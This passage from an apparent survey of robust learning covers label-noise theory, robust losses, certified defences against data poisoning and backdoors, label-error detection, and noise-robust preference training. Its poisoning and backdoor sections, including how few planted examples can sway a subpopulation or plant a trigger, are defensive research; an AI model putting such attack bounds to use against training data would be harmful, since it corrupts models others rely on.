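where $\psi$ caps each residual at $\pm k$. Nothing caps $x_i$.

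With 100 correct records at $x=1$, $y=1$ and one wrong record at $x=1000$, $y=0$, the correct records contribute at most $100k$ in size to the equation. If the line misses the wrong record by more than $k$, that record contributes $1000k$ in size, and the equation cannot balance. The line must therefore pass within $k$ of the wrong record. With $k=1.345$, the slope is 0.0001 instead of 1. An attacker who also chooses $y$ can produce almost any slope with this one record, so the breakdown point of Huber regression is 0 when inputs can be wrong.

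Neural networks have a similar weakness. The gradient for a parameter is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, multiplied by the sensitivity of that output to the parameter, and a robust loss limits only the slope.

### Random label errors

Much stronger results hold if the inputs are right and the label errors are random. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss noise-tolerant if minimising it on noisy labels gives a model as accurate on clean data as minimising it on clean labels. They proved that symmetric losses, whose sum over all $K$ possible labels is constant, are noise-tolerant under uniform noise. Mean absolute error, $1-p$, is symmetric because the probabilities add up to 1, so its sum is always $K-1$.

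The proof takes a few lines. Let $\eta$ be the noise rate and $L_i$ the loss if the recorded label is $i$. For an example whose true label is $y$, the expected loss under uniform noise is

$$(1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq y}L_i = (1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(C-L_y)$$

The equality uses symmetry. Let $R$ be the risk, the average loss over the whole clean data distribution. Averaging the expression over that distribution and collecting terms gives the risk under noise:

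$$R_\eta = \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)R + \frac{\eta C}{K-1}$$

Noise multiplies the risk by a fixed factor and adds a constant. This factor is positive when $\eta < 1-1/K$, so the noisy and clean risks rank all models in the same order and have the same minimiser.

With $K=10$, $\eta=0.4$ and mean absolute error, $C=9$ and

$$R_\eta = 0.556R + 0.4$$

A model with a clean risk of 0.1 has a noisy risk of 0.456, and one with a clean risk of 0.3 has 0.567. The better model still wins, by a smaller margin. At $\eta=0.9$ the factor reaches zero, because every label is then equally likely whatever the truth. (Ghosh and colleagues define mean absolute error as $2-2p$, which doubles the constant to 0.8.)

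Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With ten classes, its sum over the labels is 23 when the model spreads its probability evenly, and the sum grows without limit as the model becomes certain. Uniform noise therefore penalises confident predictions.

For generalized cross-entropy with $q=0.7$, the sum of the loss over all classes varies only between 11.4 and 12.9, and the same algebra bounds the effect of label noise. At 40% noise, the minimiser of the noisy risk has a clean risk at most 0.11 above the lowest possible, for a loss whose maximum is 1.43.

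### What the noise theorem leaves out

Uniform noise is a poor model of human error. Ghosh and colleagues extend their result to noise that depends on the class, but they assume that the best model has zero clean risk, that every wrong label is less likely than the right one, and that the loss for any label is at most $C/(K-1)$.

An example shows why the zero-risk condition matters. Suppose 60% of a group of indistinguishable blurry pictures show trucks and 40% show automobiles. If annotators label 40% of the trucks as automobiles and make no other mistakes, 36% of the labels are "truck" and 64% are "automobile". A model that minimises mean absolute error on these labels will predict "automobile", although "truck" is correct more often.

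*Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023) describes the theory of conventional robust losses as resting entirely on noise that is independent of the input. This is slightly too strong. Ghosh and colleagues let the noise rate vary from input to input, as long as all the wrong labels for an input are equally likely. If the lowest achievable clean risk is $\rho$ and the highest noise rate anywhere is $\eta_{\max}$, the clean risk after training on noisy labels is at most

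$$\frac{\rho}{1-\eta_{\max}K/(K-1)}$$

With ten classes and $\rho=0.1$, the bound is 0.18 for a maximum noise rate of 40%. At 80% it is 0.9, which guarantees almost nothing because mean absolute error cannot exceed 1. The result also does not cover confusions between trucks and automobiles, because people do not choose evenly among the wrong classes.

The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data, and squared error shows how much that can matter. Suppose each recorded value has an added error $\xi$ that averages zero for every input and true value. Then

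$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y-\xi)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so in theory squared error tolerates zero-mean noise. Suppose an instrument is exact except that one reading in 1,000 is too high by 1,000 and one in 1,000 is too low by 1,000. The errors average zero, but one bad reading among ten shifts the mean by 100. It takes 2,000 readings to bring the standard error of the mean down to 1.

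For symmetric losses, Ghosh and colleagues prove a finite-sample result that covers models of limited capacity, as measured by the VC dimension. As the noisy sample grows, the error rate of the model with the lowest loss on it converges to that of the best model on clean data. With ten classes, noise multiplies the sampling error in their bound by 1.8 at 40% noise and by 9 at 80%.

This result offers little reassurance about large networks because it depends on limited capacity. Unless the training set is enormous, a large network can memorise it, reaching zero training loss under mean absolute error by fitting every label, including the wrong ones.

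The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the minimiser. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that symmetric losses usually underfit, as mean absolute error does. The slow training of mean absolute error may partly explain its robustness, since small gradients on badly fitted examples make wrong labels harder to memorise.

The behaviour of cross-entropy is another reason not to give the theorem too much credit. A flexible enough model trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data would learn the noisy label frequencies. At 40% uniform noise, it would still assign by far the highest probability to the correct class of an unambiguous picture. Cross-entropy's failures under uniform noise therefore come largely from limited data and memorisation, which the theorem does not address.

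### Finding outliers by their gradients

An attacker can choose whole examples, inputs included. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, allow the attacker to inspect $n$ clean examples and replace any $\varepsilon n$ of them with anything at all. Their algorithm, SEVER, adds a filter to ordinary training:

1. Fit the model to the current examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
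3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one gradient per row.
4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component along that direction.
5. Stop if the scores are small enough in total. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1.

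Planted examples can shift the fitted model much only if their gradients are large and point in a consistent direction. Such gradients increase the variance of the full set of gradients along that direction, so the singular vector points along it.

SEVER can catch an outlier that has a small loss. In the earlier regression, trimming dropped a correct record and kept the wrong one at $x=10$. The gradients of half the squared residual there are −0.96 for each correct record and 3.85 for the wrong one. These give scores of 0.92 and 14.8, so SEVER removes the wrong record.

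Checking gradients along a direction, rather than only checking their lengths, matters even more when a model has many parameters. Suppose ordinary gradients have 10,000 independent components, each with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical gradient is about 100 long. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples can give each planted gradient a length of 100, so that none looks unusually long, and point them all the same way. This moves the average gradient by 1 in that direction, but it also raises the variance along that direction from 1 to about 100, which is easy to detect.

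The guarantee requires two conditions on the good examples, at every parameter setting in the permitted region. Their gradients must have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their average gradient must lie within $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the true average. If the underlying training method finds a point where no permitted direction lowers its training loss at a rate above $\gamma$, then with probability at least 9/10 SEVER finds a point where no permitted direction lowers the *true* average loss at a rate above

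$$\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that naive outlier removal tolerates only a contamination fraction of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ when the model has $d$ parameters. For SEVER, raising the contamination from 1% to 4% doubles the contamination term. If the loss is convex and the permitted region has radius $r$, the final loss is within $O((\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\gamma)r)$ of the best possible.

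The amount of data needed can be impractical. The theorem for least-squares regression requires a sample of order $d^5/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 inputs ($d = 100$) and 1% contamination ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), that is $10^{14}$ records, ignoring the constant. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler filter that removes a fixed share of examples in each round, and the proof does not cover this filter.

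The theorem extends to non-convex losses, but for a neural network it guarantees only a point from which small steps bring little improvement, and that point may be a bad model. A network that has memorised the planted examples also has almost no gradient on them, so the filter has little signal for detecting them. Because the guarantee concerns the average loss, a model can satisfy it and still be wrong on a few inputs that an attacker cares about.

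### A bound for outlier removal followed by training

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) approximates the most damage an attack could do to a defender who removes outliers and then trains. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds $\varepsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones. The defender discards every example outside a permitted set $\mathcal{F}$ and minimises a convex loss $\ell$ on the rest.

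The argument starts from the defender's average loss on the clean training data, which should be close to the test loss if the dataset is large enough. Adding the losses of the planted examples that survive the filter can only increase this figure, because losses are never negative. The defender's model minimises the enlarged total, so the total can be no higher for that model than for any other model $\theta$. Under a fixed $\theta$, the worst attack puts every planted example at the permitted point with the highest loss. Hence, for any $\theta$,

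$$\text{worst test loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) + \varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

If some model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 on every point the filter permits, adding 3% poison can raise the test loss to at most about 0.11. If a looser filter permits a point with a loss of 50, the bound is 1.55. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest bound, and the worst points they find during the search form a candidate attack.

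The bound relies on the approximations that training and test losses are close and that the filter removes no clean examples that matter to the model. It also requires convexity, because an attacker might otherwise steer training into a bad local minimum. Calculating the bound requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

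"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" reports tests of linear classifiers on handwritten 1s and 7s and on photographs of dogs and fish, with a filter that knew the true centre of each class. Even when the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified test error was at most 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may be poisoned. With estimated centres, an attack of the same size raised the error on the digits to 40%.

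The result does not automatically apply to trimmed losses, whose filter depends on the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) lists as an open question whether this framework can cover a defence that removes examples based on their loss.

### Ensembles in which each planted example gets one vote

Partition ensembles provide a guarantee for individual predictions without any assumption about the data distribution. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts based on the example's content. The defender trains a separate classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote on every new input. Adding or deleting one training example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

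Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and eight spread over other classes. The attacker gains most by turning a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the margin of 18 by two. Nine such changes produce a 21–21 tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by the order of the class labels, so the prediction provably survives nine insertions or deletions if "cat" comes first, and eight if "dog" does. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only four arbitrary alterations in either case.

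The certificate is valid even if the defender has only the poisoned dataset. It guarantees that training on any dataset within nine insertions or deletions of the poisoned one gives the same answer. This includes the original clean dataset if the attacker stayed within that limit, though the answer may still be wrong. The certificate also requires deterministic training, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

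The table gives some of their results. The last column is the attack size at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Attacker may | Parts | Clean accuracy | Certified attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insert or delete examples | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insert or delete examples | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
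| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete examples | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete examples | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Nine examples are less than 0.02% of CIFAR-10. More parts allow a larger margin, but each classifier has less data. With 250 parts, a CIFAR-10 classifier trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time on its own. The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn visual features from all the images and take only the labels from its own part.

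*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by putting each example in $d$ overlapping subsets. This gives $kd$ classifiers, and a planted example can affect up to $d$ of them.

Vote certificates also apply to backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), they do so only if the trigger would not work on models trained without poison. The defender treats a picture containing the trigger as an ordinary input, and the certificate shows that a few planted examples could not have changed the vote on it.

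### Bounding every model that training could produce

Some certificates apply to a single model trained in the usual way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a region that contains every set of parameters an attacker could cause training to produce. If all the models in the region give the same answer for an input, no permitted attack can change that answer.

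In the simplest version, the region is an interval for each parameter. For example, if a batch has 100 examples, the learning rate is 0.1, and every example's gradient for one parameter lies between −1 and 1, then replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.02 and the parameter by at most 0.002 in either direction. The next step starts from an interval instead of a single value, so the gradients of the untouched examples become uncertain too. The algorithm bounds those gradients, widens the interval to match, and continues to the end of training.

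Sosnin and colleagues report that this typically adds less than twice the runtime of ordinary training. But the intervals can become too wide to certify anything, because the calculation assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, though a single set of planted examples is unlikely to cause all of these worst cases together. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and the bounds are looser for multi-class cross-entropy than for regression or binary classification.

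A method based on mixed-integer programming can describe the reachable parameters exactly for squared error and hinge loss, but not for cross-entropy. Mixed-integer programs are NP-hard to solve in general.

The certificates assume that the attacker cannot affect the starting parameters, the order of the examples or settings such as the learning rate, but may know everything about the training process. A failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, since the region also contains parameters that no attack could reach.

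### Small groups and natural triggers

A dataset can be robust on average but easy to poison in one subpopulation. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) models data as a mixture of $k$ subpopulations and considers learners that decide what to predict for each subpopulation from its own members. For any dataset of $n$ examples from such a mixture, some attack that plants at most $n/k$ examples leaves these learners with less than a 50% chance of returning the model they would have learned from clean data. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 subpopulations, 50 planted examples are enough.

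The one-half limit on the breakdown point gives some intuition for this. If a group has 50 genuine members and an attacker adds 50 copies with a different label, nothing inside the group shows which half is genuine. The contamination is only 0.1% of the whole dataset but 50% of the group. This is consistent with SEVER's guarantee, because getting one group in a thousand wrong hardly affects the average loss.

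The paper points out that the theorem may not hold for a learner that doesn't make separate decisions for each subpopulation, and that it applies only to defences without human input. A diverse, carefully annotated validation set could expose an attack that no algorithm could identify from the training data alone.

Backdoors raise a more basic problem, because the poisoned data may contain nothing abnormal to find. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They support this with demonstrations rather than a formal impossibility proof. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model towards "cat". A detector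 would have to flag correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats, which could have been in the original dataset.

Guarantees in robust statistics depend on assumptions about the good data, such as SEVER's limit on the variance of the gradients. Khaddaj and colleagues observe that there is almost no formal description of image data from which to derive such assumptions. Every backdoor defence therefore has to make some assumption, for example that the trigger is small or that planted examples look different inside the network. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an extra training example containing it changes the model's output most, because a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger.

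Partition ensembles limit the effect of planted examples without having to detect them. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that the ensembles still assume that features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples, which is why the certificates hold against so few planted examples when accuracy remains competitive.

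Vote certificates also do not protect against triggers that occur naturally. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary model trained on ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball", even though nobody has tampered with the training data. An ensemble trained on the same clean data could learn the same association, and a certificate would then show only that poisoning did not cause the mistake.

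## Experiments with mislabelled data

Researchers also test robust losses directly, because the theorem on symmetric losses does not account for limited data or imperfect training. In these tests, which involve no attacker, they train models on data with known label errors and measure accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

### Flipped labels and human labels

In the most common design, the experimenter starts from a dataset with few errors and flips a set share of the training labels. The flips are either uniform or class-dependent, where class-dependent means that each affected class has one fixed wrong label. Birrell and Ebrahimi give the usual list for CIFAR-10: trucks become automobiles, birds become airplanes, deer become horses, and cats and dogs swap. The other five classes keep their correct labels. A class-dependent rate of 40% applies only within the affected classes, so it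 corrupts about 20% of the dataset. Results at "40% uniform" and "40% class-dependent" therefore involve different amounts of noise.

The other design uses labels from people. Wei and colleagues collected the labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N from paid workers. CIFAR-10N has several versions. "Aggregate" uses the majority vote of the three workers who labelled each image, and about 9% of its labels are wrong. "Worst" uses a wrong label if any of the three gave one, which raises the error rate to 40.21%. CIFAR-100N has one label per image, and 40.20% are wrong. The mistakes in "Worst" were made by real workers, but they are more than twice as frequent as a typical worker's.

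### Mean absolute error tolerates noise but learns too little

Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested several losses on both CIFAR datasets. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 47.8 |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
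| Generalized cross-entropy | 93.5 | 74.3 | 61.4 | 56.4 |
| Active-passive | 90.9 | 86.0 | 68.2 | 58.0 |
| Active-negative | 91.7 | 87.3 | 70.7 | 61.8 |
| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 74.0 | 65.9 |

On CIFAR-10, mean absolute error behaves much as the theorem suggests. Noise lowers its accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 24 for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 it reaches only 16.7% even with *clean* labels, so its failure there comes mainly from its tiny initial gradients rather than noise.

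Much of the later work on robust losses tried to fix this, beginning with generalized cross-entropy (2018) and active-passive losses (2020). The active-passive loss in the table, normalized cross-entropy plus a multiple of mean absolute error, does much better than either part alone. In separate experiments, normalized cross-entropy alone reached only 29.5% on clean CIFAR-100. Active-negative losses (2023) keep the normalized term but replace mean absolute error with a term that lowers the probabilities of the wrong classes.

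α-MAE, which Lemire Paquin and colleagues introduced, mixes mean absolute error with the unhinged loss. It recovers most of the accuracy that mean absolute error loses on clean CIFAR-100 and has the best score in the table at 40% noise on both datasets.

A good result on one dataset may not carry over to a harder one. Symmetric cross-entropy scored 87.9% on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, 18 points above cross-entropy, but its lead on CIFAR-100 was less than a point.

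### Current standings

The strongest recent results come from separate papers that do not compare their methods with one another. ANTIDOTE, the reweighting method of Birrell and Ebrahimi, dates from 2025, and α-MAE from 2026. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) adds two losses, BEF and BQF. Each has one term that separates the recorded label from the other classes and another that compares it with each of them in turn. The second term should make it harder to memorise a wrong label, because memorising often raises the probabilities of unrelated classes too.

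With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the three approaches score about the same, with α-MAE at 88.2%, ANTIDOTE at 87.7% and BQF at 87.6%. With 40% class-dependent noise the gap is much wider, with ANTIDOTE at 84.6%, BQF at 81.1% and α-MAE at 77.0%. Some of that gap may come from differences in training rather than in the losses.

Birrell and Ebrahimi also checked whether ANTIDOTE discounts the right examples. They trained a hard-threshold version on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform label noise and recorded the losses of clean and mislabelled examples. By epoch 200, most mislabelled examples had losses beyond the threshold and no longer affected training, even though the algorithm had no information about which labels were wrong.

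The gains from robust losses can be small on large datasets collected from the web. Clothing1M has a million pictures of clothes in 14 categories, with natural label errors. Hu and Ma report 68.0% accuracy for cross-entropy and 70.0% for BEF, with all the other robust losses they tested in between.

### Human errors are harder to discount

Hu and Ma tested the same losses on uniform and human label noise. Two of their datasets with human noise also have about 40% wrong labels, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of error at the same rate.

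| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-10N, "Worst" | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.1 | 61.8 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 82.3 | 75.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Active-negative | 87.0 | 80.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| BQF | 87.6 | 81.8 | 64.6 | 59.8 |

Cross-entropy does better on human noise than on uniform noise, while every robust loss in the table does worse. On CIFAR-100, BQF's advantage over cross-entropy shrinks from 25 points on uniform noise to 10 on human noise, and generalized cross-entropy's advantage shrinks from 17 points to 2.

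A plausible explanation is that people confuse classes that look alike. A network that has learned to tell most trucks from automobiles may still give "automobile" a fair probability on an ambiguous truck. If that truck is mislabelled as an automobile, the loss is therefore moderate and the example keeps much of its weight. Cross-entropy may suffer less from such errors because memorising that an odd-looking truck is an automobile does little to stop the network recognising unrelated classes, such as frogs.

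Artificial noise that depends on the image does not reproduce this pattern. Hu and Ma used a generator that chooses wrong labels based on both the image and its true class. At a 40% noise rate on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy scored 57.9% and BQF 86.7%, close to their results under uniform noise. A more realistic noise formula evidently does not guarantee errors like those people make.

Results are better at lower error rates. On the "Aggregate" version of CIFAR-10N, with 9% of labels wrong, BEF scored 90.1%, 1.5 points below its result on clean data, while cross-entropy scored 85.1%, a drop of 5.3 points. If several people label each image and errors fall to that level, a robust loss can recover most of the accuracy that the remaining errors would otherwise remove.

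### Training settings can matter more than the loss

Published scores for the same loss differ a good deal. For cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, Hu and Ma report 58.1% and Lemire Paquin and colleagues report 69.7%, both using an eight-layer network. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, separately for each loss. Weight decay makes memorising harder, so it probably caused much of the difference.

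Tuning a method for one noise rate can make it perform worse at another. Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose their settings under 80% uniform noise and kept them for every other rate. Their score for generalized cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 is 39.9% at 80% noise, well above Hu and Ma's 26.3%, but 74.3% at 40% noise, well below Hu and Ma's 82.3%. Anyone who read only the first paper would think generalized cross-entropy is a weak defence at moderate noise rates.

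The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, had an even larger effect in one test. Lemire Paquin and colleagues normally reduced it gradually, but in a further experiment they held it constant for the first 95% of training. On CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, this raised accuracy from 42.6% to 64.8% with the unhinged loss and from 45.4% to 52.0% with the active-negative loss. The change put the unhinged loss, which had been behind, almost 13 points ahead.

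On WebVision, a collection of web images, the two papers differ even on whether generalized cross-entropy helps. Lemire Paquin and colleagues list it 1.8 points below cross-entropy, while Hu and Ma list it 4.4 points above. Both used the same 50 classes and type of network.

Researchers usually have the correct labels, which practitioners lack, so settings chosen with clean validation data can make a method look better than it would be in use. Hu and Ma's results give some idea of how much tuning matters. They used largely shared settings for their main results, then tuned both losses for each task. With 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, tuning raised BEF from 80.7% to 84.0%, but with 80% uniform noise BEF did not improve. These figures measure the value of tuning for each task, and clean labels would account for only part of it.

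A short calculation suggests when clean labels matter most. Suppose a model has clean accuracy $a$ and its mistakes are unrelated to the noise. On validation data with uniform noise at rate $\eta$ and $K$ classes, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-\eta)\,a + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(1-a)$$

With ten classes and 40% uniform noise in the validation labels, models with clean accuracies of 85% and 88% score 51.7% and 53.3%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap is only 1.7 points, and with 5,000 validation images each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Noisy validation data are therefore usable but imprecise under uniform noise. Human errors are a bigger problem because a model that has learned the annotators' typical mistakes agrees with more of their labels, so a noisy validation set can favour the less accurate model.

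The same problem affects the choice of when to stop training. Hu and Ma show that in several noisy settings, accuracy under generalized cross-entropy rises quickly, then stalls or falls as the network starts to memorise wrong labels. Reporting accuracy from the epoch that scores best on clean test data would hide this decline. Birrell and Ebrahimi avoid this by reporting the last epoch.

*Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that removes the need for tuning. It adds mean absolute error to a modified cross-entropy term, which has a parameter $\mu$ that gradient descent adjusts during training. At $\mu=0$ the term is ordinary cross-entropy, and at $\mu=1$ it is a constant 1. Moving $\mu$ from 0 to 1 raises the term from 0.11 to 1 for an example with $p=0.9$, and lowers it from 4.6 to 1 for an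 example with $p=0.01$. Training therefore tends to increase $\mu$ when many examples fit badly and reduce it when most fit well. Hard but correctly labelled examples also push $\mu$ up, so the adjustment is not a clean measure of how many labels are wrong.

### Finding the wrong labels

A robust loss can also help clean a dataset. Pellegrino and colleagues tested Blurry and Piecewise-zero loss for this purpose. Their main score measures how well a system finds wrong labels, not whether a classifier trained on the cleaned data would be more accurate.

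The experiments used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset had 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels flipped uniformly, and the results are averages over 20 random trials. The baselines were cross-entropy, focal loss, generalized cross-entropy and two active-negative losses. The experiments used a small network for the first two datasets and a larger one, already trained on ImageNet, for the CIFAR images. Training lasted ten epochs.

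The detector was Confident Learning, an existing method that works as follows:

1. Split the data into five parts.
2. Train a model on four parts and predict the labels of the fifth, so that no model judges an example it has trained on.
3. Repeat until every example has a prediction.
4. Flag an example if its recorded label looks improbable *and* the model favours another class strongly enough.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong. A detector that flags 10,000 examples and catches 3,825 errors has a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 score of 0.51. The best scores on CIFAR-100 at the 10% rate are about this high, so a reviewer might still have to check many correct labels.

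| Dataset and flip rate | Cross-entropy | Focal | Generalized cross-entropy | Active-negative | Blurry | Piecewise-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| MNIST, 40% | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.737 | 0.683 | 0.826 | 0.818 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 40% | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
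| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.773 | 0.698 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.503 | 0.520 | 0.485 | 0.399 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 0.712 | 0.718 | 0.800 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.801 |

One of the two new losses has the highest score in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and flip rate. The improvement over cross-entropy is substantial at high flip rates, reaching 0.14 on CIFAR-10 at 40%. But the improvement over generalized cross-entropy on the CIFAR datasets at 40% is at most 0.003, which is no larger than the spread between trials.

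The comparison also gives the new losses an advantage. Pellegrino and colleagues tuned each new loss for every dataset and flip rate but ran the baselines at their recommended settings, which they acknowledge as a limitation. On Fashion-MNIST at 10%, generalized cross-entropy with $q=0.7$ scores 0.737, compared with 0.826 for Blurry loss. But generalized cross-entropy turns into cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0, and cross-entropy scores 0.824, so tuning $q$ would have closed nearly all of that gap.

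The best settings depend on the amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, Blurry loss works best with $\gamma=0.5$ at a 10% flip rate and $\gamma=0.8$ at 40%. The best cutoff for Piecewise-zero loss rises from 0.04 to 0.10 over the same range. Larger values make either loss disregard or reverse more of the poorly fitted examples, so it makes sense that noisier data need them. However, finding the best values required F1 scores, which can only be calculated if the wrong labels are known. Someone with an uncleaned dataset would have to guess the settings or check a sample by hand.

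Piecewise-zero loss scores much worse without the one-epoch delay before it takes over, and with longer delays its scores return towards those of cross-entropy. In a preliminary test, Blurry loss did best with no delay.

At a 10% flip rate, focal loss sometimes performs best, although it gives more weight to badly fitted examples. It leads Confident Learning to flag fewer examples, which raises precision. The new losses can find many more errors with somewhat lower precision, and a team with experts to review the flags may prefer that trade-off. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for wrong and correct labels. On that measure, at least one of the new losses matches or beats every baseline throughout.

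CIFAR-100 has some wrong labels besides those flipped for the experiment, and the scoring counts it as a false alarm when the detector finds one. Pellegrino and colleagues ran another test on CIFAR-100 test images with the known errors removed. Piecewise-zero loss then scored 0.590 at the 10% rate, up from 0.510. The models in this test also trained on the whole training set, so the cleaner labels may not account for all of the gain.

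The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of loss. An alternative detector, Area Under the Margin, takes the network's raw score for the recorded label, subtracts its highest raw score for any other class, and averages the difference over training. A low average suggests a wrong label. The method sets the threshold by assigning a small group of examples to a nonexistent class and measuring their averages.

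With plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, the margin method scored 0.745 at a 10% flip rate and 0.920 at 40%. Confident Learning scored at most 0.520 and 0.801 at those rates, whichever loss was used. The comparison is not exact, because the networks differed and the margin method trained for 150 epochs. The margin method took about 2.5 hours per run, compared with roughly 15 minutes for Confident Learning on CIFAR images.

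Piecewise-zero loss raised the margin method's score from 0.745 to 0.882 at 10% label noise, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.886 at 40%. This may be because the cutoff was the same at both noise levels.

Pellegrino and colleagues also tested detection on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. The new losses took the top two places on all three versions tested, though sometimes by a small margin. On one version, piecewise-zero loss scored 0.745, generalized cross-entropy 0.741 and cross-entropy 0.700.

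### Text generation and preference labels

Training examples for text-generation models can be wrong in a different way. For example, a news summary may name a city that the article never mentions. Ordinary training penalises the model heavily for giving that summary a low probability, which encourages it to invent details.

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) proposed loss truncation, a form of trimmed training. The model first trains normally, so that its losses carry some information, and training then drops the examples with the highest loss, up to a set share of the data. In a summarization test, human raters judged its summaries more factually accurate than those of the baselines. The method relies on unsupported details being hard to predict, so it would probably keep a false statement that recurs across the training data.

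Preference labels can also be wrong. To make a language model more helpful, developers often ask people which of two responses is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these choices. Let $h$ be the margin by which the model prefers the chosen response, measured relative to the model before this training. The loss is $\ell(h)=-\log\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$. If the annotator picked the wrong response, DPO pushes the model towards it, and pushes hardest when $h$ is most negative.

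Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for a known probability $\varepsilon$ that a preference is the wrong way round:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(h)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

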